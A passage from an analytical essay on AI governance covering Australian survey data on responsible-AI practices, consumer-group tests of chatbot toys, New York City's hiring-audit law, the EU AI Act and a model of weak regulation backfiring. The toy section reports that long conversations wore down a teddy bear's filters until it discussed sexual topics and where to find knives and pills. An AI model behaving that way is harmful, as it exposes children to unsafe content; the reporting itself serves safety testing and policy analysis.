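| Our leaders can be held accountable for AI's impact | 79% | Established clear roles with responsibility for AI | 27% |
| We have a timely process for challenging AI outcomes | 73% | Set up recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% |

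A firm that has found no security vulnerabilities has none to report, and it may still comply with every regulation. A shop owner may well believe that a complaints address counts as a process for challenging AI decisions, since an angry customer can email it and get an answer. The survey's designers meant something more formal.

The size of the gap between confidence and practice also depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant chooses. In the 2025 edition, 58% of respondents were highly confident about their human control of AI. Fifth Quadrant compared this with the 23% that had oversight measures designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points. The gap would have been 21 points if it had used the 37% that had some way for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions.

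The problem is still real. Only 34% of organizations reported regular, rigorous testing, and 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about a system they planned to buy, the least common of the 45 practices. Since 67% use systems from outside vendors, at most about a third of those buyers can have checked the vendor's claims. Checking those claims is close to the first thing the clinic would do under the new guidance.

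The lower figures are also unverified, because nobody inspected the firms. The most commonly reported practice, at 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of how the AI was developed, including its model architecture and training. Yet only 34% said they develop AI systems in-house. Some of the others commission their own systems and may have such records, but some respondents probably had more ordinary paperwork in mind.

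Researchers would learn more about adoption by surveying firms about specific events, such as when they last tested their chatbot, what they tried and what they changed afterwards. Following up with even a small sample of firms to request their test records would show how much firms overstate their testing.

### Awareness, staff and money

The 2024 Index found that 67% of respondents knew of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, an earlier government document, before the survey. Awareness was 45% in the lowest-scoring group and 94% in the highest. This pattern would be expected if firms did little because they had not heard of the guidance, but a firm that takes AI seriously is also more likely to look for guidance.

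Knowing about guidance is not enough to make organizations follow it. In the 2025 Index, which covers organizations with 20 or more employees, about a third said they had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place, and 94% had some AI standard or guideline, including their own. Even in the lowest-scoring group, 81% said they had one, yet the group carried out only four or five of the 45 practices on average. Lack of awareness therefore cannot be the main explanation for organizations of this size. It could still be for smaller businesses, since the Index excludes them and the monthly survey covers their awareness of chatbots and sales forecasting but not of the guidance.

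Lack of staff and money should show up as a difference between small and large firms. There is one, but it is modest:

| Employees | Organizations surveyed | Average score out of 100 | Share scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–99 | 97 | 40 | 9% |
| 100–249 | 97 | 41 | 7% |
| 250–999 | 117 | 45 | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 107 | 47 | 21% |

The smallest organizations in the Index had carried out an average of 13 of the 45 practices, and the largest, those with more than a thousand employees, had carried out 16. If resources were the main obstacle, the largest organizations should have carried out more.

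Experience alone could account for about three of the seven points between the largest and smallest organizations. Organizations that had used AI for at least four years scored 12 points higher than newer users, and 35% of the largest had used it that long, compared with 12% of the smallest. Cost does not explain well which practices firms choose. Giving someone clear responsibility for AI is cheap, but only 25% had done it, while 33% had set up a committee.

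Resources probably matter more below 20 employees, where nobody has measured these practices in the same detail. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 smaller businesses in 12 countries, found that maintenance costs, skills gaps and lack of time hold back their use of digital tools. The sample was not representative, and the finding concerns technology in general, not safety. Accountants Daily's *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* cites a MYOB survey in which 85% of small and medium-sized businesses had no formal AI policy. Many of them do not use AI and have little need for a policy. If 43% use AI and only those businesses have policies, about a third of users have one.

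Another explanation is that businesses may struggle to turn high-level principles into practice, as Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, suggested in the Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024). This explanation fits the clinic's difficulty with testing and would apply to firms of any size.

### Whether the shorter version helped

No one appears to have published a before-and-after measure of the 2025 guidance's effect, or even a count of its downloads. Fifth Quadrant finished the survey for its latest Index five months before the guidance came out. The Index does cover the periods before and after the launch of the original standard, and its average score fell from 44 to 43. But Fifth Quadrant expanded its list of practices from 38 to 45 in between to match the standard, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

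Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* is the closest thing to a later measurement. It reports an average score of 44 among nearly 250 organizations that used its online self-assessment. Fifth Quadrant treats the similarity to the Index's average of 43 as a sign that both samples reflect the country. But scores were more spread out in the self-assessment, where 31% of organizations fell into the lowest group and 21% into the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the Index. These organizations chose to assess themselves, so their scores cannot show what the shorter guidance changed.

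Two surveys could provide a better test with few changes. The monthly survey could ask whether a firm has read Foundations and what it did as a result. The Bureau of Statistics plans extra questions on AI in its 2026–27 survey, which could cover the smallest firms in a much larger sample. Neither would provide data from before October 2025, so the effect of cutting ten guardrails to six practices may never be known.

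### The case for voluntary guidance

The National AI Centre argues that following the guidance is good for business because sound governance should win customers' trust and give managers the confidence to use AI more widely. In Fifth Quadrant's *AI Leadership Summit 2025*, the Centre's head, Lee Hickin, says customers will trust a business that is open with them about AI. *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, on the government's website for businesses, adds that firms without large teams or budgets can gain from small steps. Guidance that firms can adapt is also easier to revise than a law, and this guidance changed after 13 months. Although the guidance is voluntary, the Centre lists privacy, consumer and negligence law among the rules that may already apply.

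The argument from trust works better for safeguards that customers can see, such as a label on a chatbot, than for those they can't, such as testing. Yet small firms are more likely to check AI output than to tell customers they use AI. More managers also accept the business case, but they aren't doing much more in practice. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Index, the share who thought the benefits of responsible AI outweighed its costs rose from 48% to 54%, while the average score fell by a point.

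Mandatory rules have had mixed results in Australia too. Since February 2025, federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described many of the statements as hard to find or uninformative.

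## Children's toys built on general-purpose chatbots

Makers of talking toys face more scrutiny than Australian businesses, which nobody inspects to see whether they follow the National AI Centre's six practices. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, buys the toys, tests them and publishes their answers. PIRG has reported on toy hazards such as lead and choking for forty years, and in 2025 it added toys that hold conversations by sending a child's words to the kind of AI model behind adult chatbots. A company that builds such a toy is both a downstream developer and a deployer, and much of its safety guidance comes from the model supplier's usage policy.

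### The first tests

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's tests of three toys (a fourth could not stay connected to the internet). The three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to the AI model of that name; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could pick another model on a website.

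The researchers asked each toy about sex, drugs, violence and dangerous household objects. They raised the mature topics first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge the question or refer the child to an adult. In the long ones, Kumma's safeguards failed. Once a researcher had mentioned a sexual topic, the bear explained it in detail, asked about the user's preferences and raised more explicit themes unprompted. It also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

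The bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when the researchers had set it to use a different model, made by the French company Mistral. Two unrelated models therefore gave unsuitable answers in the same toy, which suggests that FoloToy had added few safeguards of its own.

The tests show that the bear could say these things, but not how often it would say them to a child. Murray and colleagues present the answers as a sample because the toys respond differently to the same question at different times, and they admit that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, came closer to measuring a rate when it judged 27% of the outputs in its own toy tests inappropriate for children, but that figure also depends on what the testers asked.

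The other two toys did better, apparently with similar technology. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and its rocket kept to its limits in both long and short conversations. The Miko 3 retained very little from one prompt to the next, so a conversation could not drift towards a forbidden subject. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A toy maker that read the warning could have capped conversation length or cleared the model's memory every few minutes.

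### Suspension and relaunch

OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access within days of the report. The New York Times' *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative cited usage policies that forbid developers to "exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended all product sales while it carried out a safety audit. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that sales resumed on Monday, 24 November, after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review".

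Reports from that week disagree about which model the bear was then using. According to Gizmodo, FoloToy's website still advertised GPT-4o, the model that had failed. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month, in the portal where owners choose a model. By Thursday the website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The following month, FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* stated that the company's toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. A copy of a FoloToy product page from May 2026 has the words "Powered By GPT".

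The GPT-4o line may have been outdated text, but that is a less likely explanation for the GPT-5.1 options because the model was so new. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Either FoloToy's claim was false or the company had another way to access the model, such as an account under a different name. Coze is the most likely default for the relaunched bear because it best fits OpenAI's statement. But Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name does not identify the underlying model.

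Suspending a toymaker's account is a limited way to enforce safety guidance, because the toy can keep working with a model from another supplier, whose rules may be different. Parents cannot tell when this has happened, and neither can outside testers unless one of the companies tells them.

### Rules for users and rules for developers

AI companies write one set of rules for people who use their chatbots directly and another for developers who build on their models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. These age limits don't stop a child from talking to a toy, because the toy maker holds the account. OpenAI allows companies to build toys for young children, provided they "keep minors safe" and don't expose them to sexual or violent content.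 But OpenAI also told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with supplying a model for a toy meant for five-year-olds.

Google's stricter rule forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they used Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell toys.

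Leaving child safety to the toy maker assumes that it has the skill to make the product safe and a reason to do it, and a model supplier that asks no questions cannot know whether either is true. There are reasons to give the toy maker this role. It knows how old its customers are, and it can restrict a toy to stories and games, whereas a general-purpose model also has to answer adults such as nurses and novelists. OpenAI gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and says it checks their traffic for violations, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether developers have to use the tools.

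For its March 2026 report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, PIRG tested how many questions the suppliers ask developers. Its researchers signed up for developer access at five companies. Landymore recounts that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

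Asking applicants whether they are making something for children is a modest safeguard, because a dishonest applicant can answer no. Its main value may be that the model developer learns which customers its guidance needs to reach. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of customers who say they are making something for children. With such a list, OpenAI could have sent its warning about long conversations directly to the toy makers, instead of publishing it and hoping they would see it.

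The sign-up test does not show whether the companies' monitoring would have caught an unsafe bear later, but other evidence suggests it might not have. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had reported the conversations, although OpenAI's systems had presumably processed those that used GPT-4o. *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* describes several other bears that stayed on sale after the suspension and were advertised as running on OpenAI's models. By March 2026, PIRG had found more than two dozen toys advertised as using leading AI models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

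### The second year of tests

PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, a few weeks after the relaunch. The bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy has since advertised PIRG's verdict that the toy was "better behaved".

The improvement was still in place a year later. PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats.

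Two other toys failed much as Kumma had in 2025, with filters that became less reliable as the conversation went on. GoLabs' AI Panda, which costs $120, listed ten places to look for knives in a house and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row and suggested where to find bleach and batteries. After PIRG's 2025 tests, an Alilo spokesperson had told NBC News that the company was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough.

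Some of the failures were about privacy. A robotic pet from the company Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher even while its "Minor Mode" was on, though Ropet claims this setting stops the toy from taking new photos. A parent who turned the setting on would have had no reason to look further. The Ropet toy and Curio's rocket also listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on.

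The Miko 3 improved after the first round, when it had sometimes looked frightened or said it would be sad when a researcher wanted to leave. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that it later protested less often, and that parents could turn off its chatbot completely. Miko has defended itself by pointing out that PIRG credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Public tests can therefore help a company as well as hurt it, provided that the testers also publish good results.

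### Retailers and state laws

Within days of the second report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys PIRG had criticized, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling chatbot toys aimed at or likely to be used by under-16s until independent tests showed the toys to be safe. Amazon first replied that sellers have to comply with the law.

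The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. If sellers chose that range to satisfy an age rule, the listings are a clear case of symbolic compliance, since toys such as plush bunnies are designed for much younger children.

*Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon was removing most of its listings for AI chatbot toys by 2 December. Amazon now says that brands need its approval in advance and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. According to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, eBay had not followed Amazon, and a few toys had gotten past Amazon's restrictions.

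Amazon's removals included toys from Miko, Alilo and GoLabs. Removing the whole category is simpler than judging each toy, and PIRG's main worry, the effect of AI companions on young children's development, applies even to toys that refuse to discuss knives. But companies lost sales whether or not they had improved their products. Amazon could restore the incentive to improve through its approval process, if it publishes the requirements and makers can meet them. Fairplay has asked for that process to be transparent.

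In September 2026 California's governor signed a four-year pause on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York has passed a five-year pause, starting on 22 February, for toys intended for children 12 and under. Amazon therefore knew when it removed the toys that it would have to stop selling many of them in California within weeks. The letter and PIRG's report may have affected the timing of the removal more than the decision to remove the toys.

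### What changed Kumma

The case does not establish why FoloToy acted or what it changed in the bear. PIRG's report, the news coverage and the suspension all came within a few days. FoloToy says it chose to pause sales because of PIRG's findings, but it had also just lost access to its default model and would have had to change the product even without the press coverage. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* notes FoloToy's boast that it was the only one of the three companies in the report to suspend sales, and suggests that it may also have been the only one to get much press.

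FoloToy attributes the better behaviour to stricter content rules, tighter limits on topics and controls on its own servers that the toy's owners cannot change. Landymore thought the newer model accounted for most of the improvement. That is plausible, since OpenAI told Fox Business that GPT-5 was significantly more reliable in long conversations, where Kumma was weak. If the bear had moved to Coze, the improvement may have come from a model OpenAI had no part in.

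Kumma's portal lets owners switch models, so PIRG could have separated some of these causes in an afternoon by asking the bear the same questions with each model. FoloToy's own controls would be the likely reason if every model refused, and the model itself would be if only the newest did.

Whether the filters or the newer model made the bear safer matters for explaining why FoloToy had not made it safe in the first place. If a week's work on filters was enough, the company could have complied with OpenAI's policy all along, and it lacked either a reason to do so or knowledge of how the bear behaved in long conversations. Public testing provides both, while private feedback on performance, which has been tried extensively in medicine, would mainly provide the knowledge. If the newer model was responsible for the improvement, FoloToy may have had less control over the problem than its statements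 imply.

The case of Alilo's bunny suggests that publicity alone may not be enough to get a toy fixed. PIRG named the bunny in 2025 and the company promised a review, but the toy failed again a year later. Alilo and FoloToy differ in too many ways, however, for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the suspension.

*Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, publicly named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the three companies' newer versions and, for comparison, on products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen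 by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | 31.4% |

If progress in the technology fully explained the results, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. This comparison is not proof, since nobody measured those two companies in the first round and they may have started further behind. The named companies also knew which test to prepare for, and a better score on it does not guarantee the same improvement on other photographs.

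A stronger design for toys would be to test twenty of them, publish the results for ten chosen at random and test all twenty again six months later. PIRG could hardly agree to that, because it would have to let parents keep buying toys it knew were unsafe. It could instead copy Raji and Buolamwini by adding toys it has never named to each new round. The 2026 tests already allow a small comparison of this kind. GoLabs' panda, which was not in the 2025 report, gave explicit answers, but so did Alilo's bunny after a year of public criticism. With only seven toys in the round, one more failure in either group would change the result.

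## New York City's hiring law and duties on deployers

A toy maker that loses its account with one model supplier can move to another with different rules, but a law is harder to avoid. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has put duties directly on deployers, in this case employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it offers the longest record of how deployers respond to such a requirement.

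### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under city rules, software meets the second condition only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law does not cover an employer that gives the score the same weight as other criteria, even if it covers a competitor using the same product.

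A covered employer has to hire an independent auditor every year to measure whether the tool favours applicants of a particular sex, race or ethnicity, and post a summary of the results on its website. It also has to tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must tell candidates how to request another selection process. But according to Wright and colleagues, the employer has to provide one only where another law requires it, for example for an applicant with a disability.

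Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so an employer cannot work out what it risks by ignoring the law.

### One impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which of 1,000 applicants to interview and, for simplicity, that all of them are Black or white.

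| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 300 | 93 | 31% | 1.00 |
| White men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.97 |
| Black men | 200 | 58 | 29% | 0.94 |
| Black women | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.71 |

Black women's ratio is 22% divided by 31%, or 0.71. The problem is much less visible if the auditor looks at sex and race separately. The ratio of all women to all men is 0.93, and that of all Black applicants to all white applicants is 0.84. The law therefore also requires auditors to report combinations of sex and race.

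American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so the hospital would have to publish its ratio of 0.71 but could keep using the tool unchanged under the city's law. Federal discrimination law still applies, and the published figure could help someone bring a case under it. Wright and colleagues found no federal guidance that would protect an employer from liability for what it published to comply with a local law.

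### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether these rates reflect widespread lawbreaking. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. They do not have to disclose that decision, and nobody has a formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty under it.

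They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new industry. It may have had an audit done but withheld the results to limit its legal risk. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students did not find it. These reasons include ignorance, inability, lack of a reason to comply and a judgment that the rule does not apply. The same four explanations compete when guidance is voluntary, and they were no easier to tell apart here, where it was compulsory.

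Wright and colleagues found no reliable estimate of how many employers use the kind of tool the law covers, so the share of covered employers that published an audit is unknown. The 18 audits would represent 9% of covered employers if half of the 391 used such a tool, and 92% if only one in twenty did. The second case is unlikely, since surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment.

Almost all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may really perform that well, since vendors know the rule and have good reason to meet it. But an employer with a lower ratio has a strong reason not to publish it, because a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fines. It could also avoid finding out its ratio by never commissioning an audit. The published results are therefore probably better than the typical result, and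 they cannot show whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

The law also relies on job seekers to avoid employers whose tools look biased. To do so, they have to find and understand the audit, and the students' experience suggested that both were difficult. Even a reader who understood the hospital's 0.71 would have nothing to compare it with, since no law requires employers to publish the same figure for human recruiters.

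The city could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort. It has no central collection of audits. It could create one and require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement of whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. Some statements would be false, but inspectors could check them, which they cannot do with a missing web page.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

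The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, and is even less likely to know whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also checked the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own enforcement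 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Nobody has ruled on those 17 cases, and one company may account for more than one of them, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The contrast with the department's single finding is still striking because both groups reviewed the same documents. DLA Piper also describes the exercise as covering only audits that companies had posted. Reviewing those audits more carefully would not catch an employer that posts nothing.

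The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to send complaints to the right place, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could reduce null compliance more than the other changes, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the tool's score affects the recruiter's decisions.

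The department has since gained a more aggressive leader. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months in office of Commissioner Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. Levine's approach to AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

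It is unclear how far the department's powers extend. WilmerHale writes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but in a discussion of the city's consumer protection law. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The department can find out what the students could not if it can demand hiring records from employers that have posted no audit.

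WilmerHale tells clients to list any automated hiring tools they use, and DLA Piper gives similar advice. Law firms earn money by warning clients about enforcement, which is a reason to discount their predictions. But it also gives them a commercial interest in telling employers about the rule, a channel that voluntary guidance lacks.

In October 2026 the department proposed another duty on deployers. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose when they use automated customer service and let customers talk to a person instead. If the rule applied to the clinic with the booking assistant, a patient could tell within a minute whether the clinic was following it. Complaints therefore work much better for enforcing a duty like this than for enforcing one that depends on how a recruiter weighed a score.

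The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers a separate state audit that dealt with this reliance. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more carefully or simply using more tools.

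### Data that only the vendor holds

Most employers lease their hiring tools from software vendors. Wright and colleagues note that a full audit requires access to a tool's inner workings and training data, which neither the employer nor its auditor usually has.

An employer can calculate an impact ratio with less than that, using its own records of who applied and whom the tool selected, but at a small firm the result means little. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and the tool selects six men and five women. The women's ratio is 25% divided by 30%, or 0.83, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.67, below the threshold. The vendor may have records from hundreds of customers and could calculate a much steadier figure, although that figure could mislead an employer with unusual applicants or settings.

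The employer also depends on the vendor to fix any problems the audit finds, because only the vendor can retrain the tool. The employer can stop using the tool or give its score less weight. Giving the score less weight may mean the law no longer applies, in which case the employer doesn't have to publish an audit.

New York placed the duty on employers partly because a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. Discrimination law also traditionally concerns the employer's decision about a person, which the vendor does not make. Employers can ask the vendor for an audit, but DLA Piper warns them not to assume it complies with the law. An employer that posts a vendor's audit without checking whether it fits how the employer uses the tool may comply only symbolically. Federal rules on some health software have instead required the vendor to supply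 information.

### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both deployers and *providers*, its term for those who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. The Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

The vendor of a hiring tool, as provider, has to manage the tool's risks, test it, document how it works and write instructions for employers. The employer, as deployer, has to follow those instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor its performance and tell workers it is in use. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties. This division matches each company's duties to what it knows more closely than New York's law does. The vendor tests the tool because it has the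 data, and the employer is responsible for how its recruiters use the results.

If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model developer has duties too. As Williams, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), the developer must give documentation to those who build on the model and, if the model poses systemic risk, must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattack. In principle, safety information passes from the model developer to the vendor and from the vendor to the employer, and each has a legal duty to do something with it.

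The middle and last parts of that chain are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment did not postpone the model developers' duty to provide documentation. Until December 2027, a vendor of hiring software can therefore receive documentation about the underlying model without having any high-risk duty to act on it. Because of the delay, there are also no European results to compare with New York's.

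### Whether to regulate downstream developers

Williams and colleagues focus on downstream developers and leave out organizations that use a model without modifying it. Their arguments therefore apply to the software company that built the clinic's booking assistant, but not to the clinic.

The case for regulating such companies starts with their ability to undo the original developer's safeguards. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a downstream company could override that training. The company could also increase risk unintentionally, by improving a useful capability that also has harmful applications. Changes like these can defeat the purpose of a law that binds only the original developer. That developer cannot predict every modification, and a regulator with no power over downstream companies may be unable to intervene when the developer's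 safeguards fail.

Downstream developers, however, are numerous and spread around the world, and they range from individuals to large corporations, so no single set of rules would suit them all. Many lack the access to the model or the information they would need to find and fix its risks. Compliance also tends to burden small companies more than large ones, and heavy rules could discourage useful adaptations that the original developer would never make.

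Governments could instead require the original developer to limit what others can do with its model. This is easier to enforce because there are fewer original developers and they have more money. However, a developer liable for its customers' changes may forbid harmless ones too. It also has little control over copies of a model that anyone can download. Williams and colleagues' third option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to downstream developers, but they think this may not be enough.

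They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups, rules that make the original developers reduce the risks from later modifications, and targeted duties only for those downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The second seems to me better founded than the first. Australia has offered voluntary guidance since 2024 without publishing any evidence that it changed what businesses do. But relying on the original developer also has risks, as the toy bear case shows. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy, but it acted only after a consumer group had tested the bear, and the toy was soon back on sale.

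### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that downstream rules can make the final product less safe by giving the model developer a reason to do less about safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but doesn't require their suppliers to do anything, so the suppliers may relax their own checks.

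The simplest version of the model has two firms. A model developer makes the product safe up to some level, and a specialist company then adds to that. The product's final safety is the sum of their efforts. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals final safety, and here the firms split it equally. The cost of effort rises steeply, as the square of the amount:

Each firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (its own effort)²

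Without regulation, each firm increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. An extra unit of effort brings in 0.50 and costs twice the firm's current effort, so each firm stops at 0.25, and final safety is 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.49, which is below its current level. The model developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. If the developer does nothing, the specialist must supply all of the effort. It would earn 0.245 and spend 0.240, leaving just enough profit to stay in business. The developer would earn 0.245 at no cost, up from a profit of 0.188. It therefore drops its effort from 0.25 to zero, and final safety falls to 0.49.

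The same formulas show what happens under other rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
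| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The worst requirement is just above 0.375, the point at which doing nothing becomes more profitable for the developer, and it would reduce final safety by a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer, although the specialist does almost all the work and earns nothing. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against weak duties on downstream companies than against strong ones.

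When the rules bind both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Both would have liked to do more from the start, but a firm that makes an extra effort pays the whole cost and gets only half of the revenue. Under the rules, each firm knows that the other will contribute too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In a later version of the paper, firms also invest in performance, and the result extends to cases where they would put some effort into both safety and performance without regulation. Rules that bind only the model developer do not backfire in that version. The general proof uses a requirement just below the level the firms would reach anyway, where the loss of safety can be tiny. It shows that backfiring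 can happen under a wide range of conditions, but not that the damage is usually large.

### How far the model applies

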